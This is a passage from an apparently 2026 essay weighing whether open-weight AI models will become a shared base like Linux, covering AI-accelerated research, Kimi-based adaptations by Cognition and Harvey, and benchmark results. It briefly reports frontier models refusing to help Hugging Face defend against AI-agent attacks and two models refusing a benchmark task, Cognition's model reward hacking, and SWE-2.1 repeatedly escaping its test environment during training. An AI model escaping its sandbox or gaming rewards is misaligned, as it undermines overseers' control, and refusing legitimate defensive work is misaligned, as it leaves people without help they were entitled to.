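The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, also from 2026, adds evidence that developers are concentrating on a few open models. About 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, account for nearly half of all downloads. A shared base would produce this pattern, although a download does not show that anyone built a product. The Open Source Initiative also warns that those who maintain widely used models may lack the means to continue, citing Mozilla's finding that open models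 have 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue.

Much depends on whether the standard for "good enough" stays fixed. A company that needed a web server in 2000 needed it to do a fairly fixed job, and once Linux could do that job, improvements to a proprietary system like Solaris were worth little extra. In AI, customers keep finding uses for the best models' newest abilities. If most spending goes to those new uses, open models could take over each kind of work as it becomes routine and still never earn most of the money. Lorica allows for a similar outcome when he writes that open models might end up like Android, with most of the users, and proprietary models like iOS, with most of the profits.

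### Why Linux won

Linux had many advantages at once, so its success alone cannot show which of them mattered, though comparing it with its rivals helps a little. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had developed a version of Unix called BSD, and a free edition for Intel PCs appeared in 1992. That year AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued over the code, which gave companies reason to avoid BSD until the parties settled in 1994. Torvalds later said he would probably never have written Linux if a free BSD had been available for his PC when he started. Both systems were open source, so openness does not explain why Linux pulled ahead. Some people credit Linux's copyleft licence, since BSD had a permissive one, but the lawsuit is at least as good an explanation.

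Cheap hardware would have hurt Sun even without Linux. Microsoft's server version of Windows was proprietary, but it ran on the same Intel machines and also took business from Unix. Openness better explains why companies with thousands of servers, such as Google, chose Linux over Windows. They paid no fee for each machine and could alter the system to suit themselves. Open models offer both advantages, but they run on much the same expensive chips as proprietary models, so they will get no help from a hardware change like the one that undermined Sun.

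The history of Linux is also a reason not to make too much of Meta's failure to meet its own date. Linux took about ten years to win IBM's backing and eighteen to outlast Sun as an independent company, and in 1994 there was little sign that it would win. By 2001 observers could see one, because IBM was paying its own engineers to improve an operating system that it did not own and that its rivals could use. The closest equivalent in AI would be competing companies jointly paying to train the next version of a model that none of them controls.

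## The case that the strongest models will stay proprietary

People who expect the strongest models to stay proprietary think the leading companies will keep their lead over anyone who gives a model away, because AI developers can use their best model to help build its successor, often before anyone outside the company has access to it. Having a good operating system gave Sun's engineers little help in writing a better one. People who hold this view also expect customers with difficult work to keep paying for the best models, and they think other industries are a better guide to AI than Linux is.

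They could be right about the strongest models even if most AI products come to run on weaker ones that anyone can download.

### AI that helps to build AI

A lead could widen because stronger models do more to speed up their developer's work. As an invented example, suppose the best proprietary model is six months ahead of the best open one, and both have been improving at the same pace. AI assistance then doubles the proprietary developer's pace but raises the open developer's by only half because its models are weaker. After a year, the gap in ability has doubled. The open developer is still six months behind, since the leader now makes the same progress in less time, but after another year it is nine months behind.

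The size of the effect depends on how much better the newest models are at research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this, the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It has eight tasks of the kind AI developers work on, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the program, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results, and the first model then plans its next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two per task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

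A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needed, so a model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since. At the recent rate, a developer whose best model was six months old would need four times as much computing time to get the same result as a developer with the newest model.

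The advantage looks much smaller if one compares only the final results, ignoring the time taken. Final results have doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so six months' progress improves them by about a third. Both figures can be right, because results improve slowly towards the end of a run, and a slightly better result can take many more hours.

The tasks also suited AI, since each gave quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. They classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. AI models doing research have so far mostly tuned and recombined published methods, which rivals can also read about. Rivals can rent Opus 5.5 too, so a company's lead helps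 it pull further ahead only to the extent that it has something better in-house or can stop competitors from using what it sells.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives a rare outside look at a leading developer's own use of AI in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team spent eleven weeks studying internal performance data and staffing records and interviewing about fifteen employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR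 had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore cannot check the conclusion, but Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated how much AI must help researchers for AI progress to double in pace. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. AI research assistants speed up only improvements in the methods, so those must come two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work to find improvements two to three times as fast. Easy ideas also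 run out sooner, so Cotra's rough guess is that researchers now need to be about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. If she is right, Linux's greatest strength, its thousands of contributors, would count for much less in AI. Contributors can work on separate parts of a system at once, but they cannot speed up a chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last.

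Evidence from OpenAI is easier to inspect but harder to interpret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, although the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

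AI assistance is one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) prefers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample was small.

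Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. During those years, companies that shared one pretrained model could still have used post-training to build models with very different capabilities, as the Linux analogy requires. Since early 2026 pretraining has been improving quickly again, which makes an ageing shared base a greater disadvantage.

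### Whether rivals can keep up

OpenAI's lead in 2024 did not last. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on a general index of ability. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and overtook OpenAI's. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, METR may have attributed to AI assistance some gains that came from a method spreading from one company to another.

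Staff also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, later founded Thinking Machines. That company has released Inkling, an open-weight model that RedMonk calls one of the rare exceptions to China's dominance among the best open models of 2026.

Shared methods do not help all developers equally, though. Many improvements to training do little for small models and much more for large ones, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains. In its invented example, a design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times the computing power four times as efficient. If a developer at each scale read about the design in the same paper, the richer one would gain far more.

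A shortage of computing power could also limit the leaders. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic shows that a shortage of computing for experiments doesn't completely stop AI researchers from speeding things up, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow them later. More AI researchers would then add little, and the lead would depend more on who could buy chips.

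The leaders might slow down on purpose. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. If the leaders stopped at such a limit and open developers did not, the gap between them would close.

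Competition among several proprietary companies would not by itself produce a shared base. It lowers prices and lets customers switch providers, but they would still be renting the models. For a shared base to exist, one of the companies would have to release a model near the frontier openly. The company with the most reason to do so is probably one that has fallen behind and has little revenue to lose.

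### Paying for the best model and the product around it

A cheaper model can cost more overall when its mistakes are expensive to fix. Suppose a programming task costs $20 with the best proprietary model and $4 with an open one, but the open model fails on one more task in every ten. If each failure takes $300 of an engineer's time to fix, the extra failures add an average of $30 a task, more than the $16 saved. If each failure takes only $20 to fix, they add $2 a task, and the open model is still $14 cheaper.

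Spending on the leading models has grown fast enough to suggest that many customers have the expensive kind of work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covers. This revenue pays for more computing power, which is a second way a lead can reinforce itself. But Todd also thinks that fierce competition from open models tends to keep prices below what the work is worth.

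Customers do not always want the most capable model, even when they are willing to pay for it. Many engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis were happy to give up a little quality for answers that came 2.5 times as fast, at six times the price. They were reluctant to move from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to the slightly better Opus 4.7 because the fast service was not yet available for 4.7. When they did move, they mostly noticed new features, not better raw performance. These engineers probably would not have left for a model just because it was cheap, although companies that host open models can also compete on speed and features.

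A model is harder to replace when it comes with its own tools. A company that sells both a model and a coding program can train the model to use that program well. Customers then write instructions that suit how the model responds, connect it to their files and decide what it may do without approval. An open standard, the Model Context Protocol, makes it easier to reuse those connections with another model, much as Linux's similarity to Unix made it easier to move programs between them. But a customer who changes models must still check that the new one does all the work correctly.

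The iPhone is a precedent for selling the whole product. On 26 July 2024, the Apple writer John Gruber replied to the complaint about Apple in Zuckerberg's letter that there were compelling arguments that the iPhone's operating system had succeeded because of Apple's control.

Some customers have nevertheless switched quickly. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a gateway like Vercel's, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. Customers who use a gateway can switch more easily than companies that have built their work around one supplier's tools.

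A proprietary service can also refuse a job, so for some difficult work the best model available is an open one. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, frontier models declined to help with its defence, so the company used the Chinese open-weight model GLM. Jaffe and Sherburn left out one of their eight tasks for two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, because both refused to do it.

### Other industries as precedents

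In the same reply to Zuckerberg, Gruber wrote that he was unsure how good the Linux analogy was, because AI might not have a single winner. He agreed with people who thought language models had no "moat", or lasting protection from competitors, and he saw little reason to bet on a proprietary product without one. He thought programming languages might be a better analogy than Linux, because dozens of them coexist and all are open source, even those that companies lead. But a few people can create a programming language on ordinary computers, which is not true of a leading AI model.

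Windows stayed dominant on the desktop because the programs people wanted ran on it, and developers kept writing for it because most people had it. An American court found in 1999 that Windows had at least 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs.

Google kept its lead in web search after publishing many of its methods. Its founders described their ranking system in 1998, and its engineers published the designs of their main data-processing systems in 2003 and 2004. Outside programmers used those designs to write Hadoop, an open-source program that many companies adopted for their own data. Yahoo, Hadoop's main early backer, used it to run a rival search engine, but agreed in 2009 to let Microsoft supply its search results. In 2024 an American court found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and that it used data from those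 searches to improve its results.

Cloud companies have made money from code that anyone can copy. Elastic developed Elasticsearch, an open-source program for searching a business's own data, and in 2015 Amazon began renting it out as a service. Amazon could do this without owning the program because it had the data centres to run it. In 2021 Elastic put later versions under a more restrictive licence, and Amazon began developing its own version from the last open one.

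Chip manufacturers also publish papers, lose engineers to one another and buy many of the same machines. Even so, the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from about two dozen in the early 2000s to three after GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018. Each generation of factories cost more than the last, and manufacturers learn to avoid defects largely by producing chips in huge numbers.

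The scores below are rough judgements.

| | Smallest useful contribution | Cost of serving one more user | Speed of improvement | Ease of switching | Gain from scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux on servers | Tiny: a few lines of code | Almost nothing | Moderate | Fairly easy from Unix | Moderate: more contributors and supported hardware |
| Windows on the desktop | Small for an application; outsiders could not change the system | Almost nothing | Slow | Hard | Large: more users attract more programs |
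| Web search | Large: a copy of most of the web and a way to rank it | Very low | Fast at first, then moderate | Easy, but few people do it | Large: more searches improve the results |
| Cloud services on open code | Tiny for the code, huge for the data centres | Moderate: machines and electricity | Moderate | Hard once a customer has stored much data | Large: cheaper machines and fuller use of them |
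| Chip manufacture | Huge: a working factory | High: materials and factory time | Fast | Hard: customers must adapt their designs | Very large: practice and shared factory costs |
| AI models | Huge for pretraining, small for tools and adaptations | Moderate: chips and electricity | Very fast | Easy for simple applications, harder for assistants | Large: bigger training runs and more revenue to fund them |

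AI most resembles chip manufacturing, which also improves quickly, rewards scale and requires a very large investment before a newcomer has anything useful to offer. They differ most in how easily customers can leave. A chip designer who changes manufacturer may need a year or more to adapt a design, whereas a developer can often move a simple application to another model in days. An AI company that falls behind could therefore lose customers much faster than a chip manufacturer.

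Competing chip designers can also share a proprietary supplier more comfortably than companies that build products on AI models can. TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, does not sell chips of its own design, so Nvidia and AMD can both rely on it without funding a direct competitor. The leading AI developers sell coding tools and assistants that compete with their customers' products, which gives those customers a reason to want an open model even if it is somewhat worse.

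The cost of serving users makes AI more like cloud services than like Linux. Copying Linux to another server costs almost nothing, so its price could fall to zero. Every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity, so a customer who chooses an open model still pays for those and saves only the developer's mark-up.

Web search, like AI, benefits from scale and is easy for users to leave, and Google's success suggests that easy switching can't be relied on to break up a lead. AI models may not improve as directly from use as search results do. Among AI products, only assistants are likely to be as hard to leave as Windows. AI most clearly resembles Linux in how easily users can switch and in the small contributions people make to the software around the model.

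People who expect open models to win reply that a technology tends to become a commodity, sold mainly on price, when it stops improving quickly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability has been falling about 40-fold a year, so a job that cost $1,000 one year would cost $25 the next. At that rate, a proprietary developer that stopped improving its models would soon have little to sell.

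The best models are still improving, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examines four measures of progress, three of which sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed a steady trend. The chip industry suggests that commodity products can coexist with a proprietary frontier. Many factories can make the older chips used in cars and washing machines, but very few manufacturers make the newest ones.

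## The case for a shared base with proprietary adaptations

A company that needs a good AI model can download an open-weight one, train it further on its own kind of work and keep the result private, instead of renting a model or training one from scratch. If many competitors did this with the same few models, AI would have a shared base and proprietary adaptations, even if the strongest models stayed proprietary.

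People who expect a mixture like this disagree about what competitors will share. Rivals could share the weights of one model and post-train it in different ways. They could share a small model that one developer gives away while selling a larger one. Or the models could stay proprietary while everyone shares the tools and protocols around them. All three arrangements already exist.

The Kimi models are the best example of rivals training the same weights. Cursor and Cognition both sell AI software that writes and tests code, and each built its own model on a version of Kimi. *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that Cursor used Kimi K2.5, Cognition used K2.7, and Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, used K3. Cosine, a British company that maintains old code for banks and airlines, used K2.6. Thomson Reuters, which also sells legal software,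 started from a Chinese open model too. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, compared sending requests to another company's model to paying rent, and training one's own to buying a house, because the company's data then builds up into an asset. However, a model loses its value much faster than a house does.

Meta now uses an open-core approach like GitLab's, giving away one model and selling a better one. Lambert judged its free model, Muse Spark Open, to be the strongest American open-weight model by a clear margin in October 2026. He counted more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one before that week's releases. Companies that want an American base therefore depend heavily on how large a gap Meta chooses to keep between the free model and its paid series, Muse Wonder.

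Shared tools are the most settled of the three arrangements. PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks, began at Meta and moved to the Linux Foundation in 2022. OpenAI, which keeps most of its models' weights private, adopted it in 2020. vLLM, which began at Berkeley, runs a trained model for many users at once while wasting little memory. A programmer can improve either tool with a few lines of code, and everyone gets the improvement in the next version, so the printer-fix story applies almost unchanged. But if rivals shared only tools, most AI products would still run on rented models, and the forecast would be wrong about the shared base.

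### A small core with standard interfaces

Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books who helped to popularise the term "open source", argued in summer 2026 that people debating AI focus too much on weights and licences. In the mid-1990s Netscape and Microsoft each tried to win the web server market by building every feature into its own product. The open-source Apache server stayed small and let anyone attach new parts to it, and within a few years it was by far the most popular. Unix attracted outside contributors despite AT&T's proprietary licence, because its small programs all exchanged text in the same way. OpenOffice had an open licence, but it was one large block of code and never built much of a community. O'Reilly concluded that a small core with standard interfaces matters more than the licence, because it lets people extend a system without asking permission and replace a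 part when a better one appears.

O'Reilly's main example in AI is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024. Without a common protocol, 20 applications and 50 tools could need 1,000 connections, one for each pair. With one, each application and tool needs to support only the protocol, for a total of 70 implementations. The protocol now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which O'Reilly considers at least a partial guarantee of its independence. He and two co-authors have argued that open access to a customer's data and tools keeps the market open whether the model is open or proprietary.

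A language model fits O'Reilly's description of OpenOffice better than his description of Apache. What it learned about contract law in training is spread across its weights and mixed with everything else it learned, so nobody can replace that part with a better one. O'Reilly's argument therefore explains why publishing weights has not by itself produced anything like the community around Linux. It also suggests that outsiders will do most of their work around the model. Addy Osmani, who organises a conference with O'Reilly, told him that almost none of the people Osmani works with change a model's weights, but they constantly rewrite the software and instructions around it.

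But standard interfaces do not give a company any right to the model behind them. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI planned to stop supplying models directly to Cursor on 12 November 2026. Cursor's customers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts, but some of Cursor's most convenient features would not work that way. Moonshot could not have withdrawn Kimi from a company that had already downloaded it.

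O'Reilly himself reports a trend that weakens the case for relying on interfaces alone. The developer Drew Breunig told him that each new proprietary model has more of its behaviour fixed in the weights and less set by instructions that customers can edit. Breunig has started using Kimi and the Chinese model GLM because they follow his software's directions more readily, not because of their price. Some of the shared layer also has an owner with its own interests. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for the model-sharing site Hugging Face in September 2026.

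### How a company turns an open model into its own

The company first chooses a base model that is already good at related tasks, has an acceptable licence and is small enough to run at a profit. Harvey and Cognition both chose Kimi K3, which can take in a million tokens at once (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). That capacity matters for work on long contracts or large programs. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A company can choose more than one base. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a general legal model made from K3, two specialised models made from GLM-5.2 and a fourth made from a small Qwen model.

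Next it needs material to train on. Harvey made about 1,750 practice tasks for Tenet, its general legal model, by combining public legal documents, computer-generated cases and work by human experts. It hired many of the experts through Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers, and used no customer data. Each task has a short request like one a law firm's partner might send to a junior colleague, a folder of documents with the important facts scattered among irrelevant ones, and a list of about 50 things a good answer must contain.

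One way to use such material is to have the model imitate good examples. Harvey did this with GLM-5.2 for the document checks that lawyers do before a company takeover. Harvey had the model attempt the checks many times, then trained it on the attempts that covered the documents most thoroughly. This largely fixed its tendency to delegate too little of the reading to helper models.

Harvey used reinforcement learning for Tenet, with the model attempting each task eight times. An older Kimi model grades each attempt against the list, and the reward depends on the share of items it satisfies and the number of legal issues it resolves, with a bonus for a perfect answer. If an attempt earns reward *r*, and the eight rewards have mean *m* and spread *s*, the attempt's advantage is (*r* − *m*)/*s*. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average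 attempts less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, so useful tasks are those the model sometimes does well and sometimes badly. Writing such tasks and reliable ways to grade them takes much of the effort.

Harvey left K3's original weights unchanged and trained small additions to them, a method called low-rank adaptation. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. For a table with 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, Harvey's version would train two thin tables, one with 64 columns and the other with 64 rows, and add their product to the original. The original table has 49 million numbers, while the two thin ones together have fewer than 900,000. The private part of a model adapted this way is therefore a comparatively small file that is useless without the shared base.

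The training used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, that would cost a little over $1 million, not counting staff, expert lawyers and failed experiments. A start-up with a few hundred customers might afford this, but it could not afford to pretrain a model like K3.

Programming is easier to grade than legal work because a computer can run the finished code. But a model may learn to pass the checks without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cognition tested its practice tasks automatically, discarded those from which the model learned little and rewrote others to make them harder to cheat (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, *SWE-1.7*, 2026). For the next model, SWE-2, it also reduced the reward for each attempt according to its cost. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) gives the reward as *R* = *S*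 − *λC*, where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *C* is the cost and *λ* determines how much the cost counts. If *λ* were 0.1 per dollar, a success that cost $1 would earn 0.9 and one that cost $4 would earn 0.6. Cognition used a different *λ* for each level of effort that a customer can select, so that one model could do both quick and thorough work.

A company that trains a model this way also takes over some of the original developer's responsibility for safety. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (Cognition, 2026) reports that the model found new ways out of its isolated test environment four times during training, setting off an alarm each time. The training made the model better at breaking into computer systems, so Cognition had to add its own safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

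Finally, the company builds the harness, the software that gives the model its documents and tools and controls what happens to its answers. The harness can matter more than the training. On the corporate-law part of Mercor's APEX Agents test, plain Kimi K3 scored 58.8% in Mercor's own harness and 67.5% in Harvey's, and Tenet scored 74.0%. The harness thus accounts for 8.7 of the 15.2 points gained. The same harness raised the score of Anthropic's Fable 5 by 7.7 points but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2. Training mattered more in the takeover checks, where a new harness brought GLM-5.2 to 46.1% of the required points and training in that harness raised it to 60.1%. The best other system reached 43.8%.

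Many companies will stop at the harness because a plain open model is good enough for them. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business-software company DevRev, told Gillin that open and proprietary models were almost equally accurate on the office tasks in DevRev's test. If his customers are typical, most adaptations will be software built around an unchanged model, and only a minority of companies will train their own, as Cognition and Harvey do.

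### How much the training adds

Cognition released SWE-1.7, its model based on Kimi K2.7, on 8 July 2026. SWE-1.7 scored 42.3% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, against 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code, Moonshot's own programming version. It also beat Kimi K2.7 Code by 81.5% to 72.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks done by typing commands, and by 77.8% to 73.5% on a test of repairing code in several programming languages. Pan and colleagues took the results as evidence against a "post-training ceiling", the idea that more reinforcement learning does little for a model that has already had a lot of it.

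The gain was largest on FrontierCode, a test that Cognition itself designed. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A maintainer lists the faults that would make them reject a contribution outright, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. This standard is demanding and realistic, but Pan and colleagues say that Cognition applied its principles of good programming to both the test and SWE-1.7's training, so one would expect the model to do particularly well on it.

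Kimi K3 left less room for improvement at first. SWE-2, which Cognition made from it in September, scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main against K3's 44.2%, a gain less than half as large as SWE-1.7's. SWE-2 gained four to six points on each of the other three tests Cognition published. Cognition also reported that SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode while costing 64% less to run. That saving may matter more to its customers than a few points over K3.

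SWE-2.1, made from the same base and released on 24 November, scored 41.3% on a harder second version of FrontierCode, where SWE-2 had scored 24.1%. Plain K3 had scored 17.7% in October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). With a wider range of tasks and steadier training, Cognition had improved K3 several times as much as it had two months earlier. Even on this test, the best proprietary models were still ahead, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 47.3%.

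Harvey's results for Tenet, which it introduced in August as a research preview, are more mixed. The clearest gain was on Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), where a piece of work must meet every one of dozens of requirements to pass. Tenet passed only 19.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for plain K3, according to Fireworks AI, which trained the model with Harvey. An attempt cost $5.92 with Tenet and $5.62 with K3, so the cost per passing piece of work fell from about $52 to about $30.

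Harvey also designed LAB Contracts, where Tenet scored 11.3% against K3's 9.3%. It reserved only 50 tasks for this comparison, so the difference amounts to one task. On Redline Bench, which tests contract negotiation, Tenet scored 55.5% against 49.3%. This is probably the best evidence that the training helped, because the legal-services company Crosby wrote the test and Harvey ran it in Crosby's harness. Mercor, which wrote APEX Agents, also helped prepare Harvey's training data, but Harvey states that Tenet had not been exposed to the test. On the hardest questions in a test of professional reasoning, Tenet's score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which Harvey did not consider significant. The training evidently made Tenet better at carrying out long assignments but added little to its knowledge of law.

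Both companies still rent proprietary models. Harvey said when it launched Tenet that it still had to bring the research into its products, although The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes Tenet as a replacement for the models of OpenAI, one of Harvey's investors. Cognition uses SWE-2.1 for ordinary security scans and proprietary models such as Anthropic's Mythos for deeper ones.

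### How long the advantage lasts

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eight days after Cognition released SWE-1.7, and published the weights on 27 July. In Cognition's own figures from September, plain K3 beat SWE-1.7 on all four tests. On one of them, DeepSWE 1.1, K3 scored 68.5% and SWE-1.7 scored 37.7%. For the 45 days between the release of K3's weights and the launch of SWE-2, anyone with enough hardware could run a free model that outscored SWE-1.7.

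The table shows what happened to each of Cognition's adaptations when the next general Kimi model appeared. All scores are percentages.

| Adaptation | Test | Its base | The adaptation | Next Kimi model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7, July | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1 | 42.3 | 44.2 |
| SWE-1.7, July | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 88.3 |
| SWE-2, September | FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7 | 24.1 | 19.9 |
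| SWE-2, September | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | No figure | 24.2 | 59.7 |
| SWE-2.1, November | FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7 | 41.3 | 19.9 |
| SWE-2.1, November | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | No figure | 50.0 | 59.7 |

SWE-1.7 lost its whole advantage on both tests. SWE-2 kept about two-thirds of its small lead on FrontierCode but fell far behind Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench less than eleven weeks after its release. Cognition released SWE-2.1 after K3.1, so it is too early to know how its standing will change. SWE-2.1 led K3.1 by more than 21 points on FrontierCode and trailed it by almost ten on Terminal-Bench.

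Terminal-Bench tasks set out in detail what the program must do, whereas much of the difficulty in FrontierCode 2.0 comes from what the request leaves out, such as a project's conventions or a second copy of the same bug elsewhere in the code. K3.1 was barely better than K3 at handling these omissions, so Moonshot's general improvements seem not to have taught it what a careful maintainer wants. A company that knows its customers' unwritten standards may therefore keep an advantage in this kind of work after losing its lead in general ability.

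Cognition may also do well on FrontierCode because it wrote the test. But SWE-2.1 also led K3.1 by 12.5 points on ProgramBench and by 16.1 on SWE Marathon, so its whole advantage is unlikely to come from one favourable test. The two models were about level in answering questions about code. Cognition chose which results to publish, so an outside comparison on private tasks would be more convincing.

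Legal work offers a rougher comparison between adapting a model and waiting for a better one. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran LAB with its own harness and grader. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks in that version and K3 passed 26.7%, so changing the base added almost 27 points. In Harvey's version, plain K3 passed 10.8% and Harvey's training added nine points, bringing Tenet to 19.7%. Plain K3's two scores differ by almost 16 points, more than Harvey's training added, so Tenet's score does not mean that it is worse than the plain K3 that Artificial Analysis tested.

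When a new base model comes out, a company that adapted the old one cannot simply copy its changes across, but it can repeat its training on the new base, as Cognition did. It can reuse its practice tasks, grading methods and training software, which improve with each round and which rivals do not get by downloading the next Kimi. The trained weights of any one version lose their value much faster, and a company that stops after one round may soon be selling something worse than the free model.

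### Cursor and the temptation to leave

Cursor's first model known to come from Kimi was Composer 2, which it released early in 2026 and promoted as cheap and fast at long programming jobs. Cursor did not mention at first that it had started from Kimi K2.5, and acknowledged this in a technical report only after outsiders had found out, as 爱范儿 recounts. Moonshot's licence for the original K2 required any product with more than $20 million a month in revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently, according to Willison. So a large company may not be free to keep such a base secret.

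Composer 2.5 also used a Kimi base. In Cognition's July comparison, the newer Kimi K2.7 Code beat Composer 2.5 on FrontierCode, 30.1% to 25.6%, and was slightly ahead on code repairs in several programming languages. Composer 2.5 led on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 76.0% to 72.7%. Cognition competes with Cursor and designed FrontierCode, but the pattern resembles what soon happened to Cognition's own SWE-1.7.

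By then Cursor had decided to make its own base. ChinaTechNews' *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026), a summary of a post from the website Next Big Future, reported in June that Cursor was training a programming model from scratch. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was providing 10 to 20 times as much computing power as Cursor had used before. The plan was for a model with 1.5 trillion parameters within weeks, and models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion a month or two later. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the two have since worked together on SpaceX's Grok models.

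Cursor had not fully left the shared base by late November. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on 20 November that Cursor's parent company "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*), so Cursor was presumably still using them. The committees also found Chinese models in use at Airbnb and DoorDash (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

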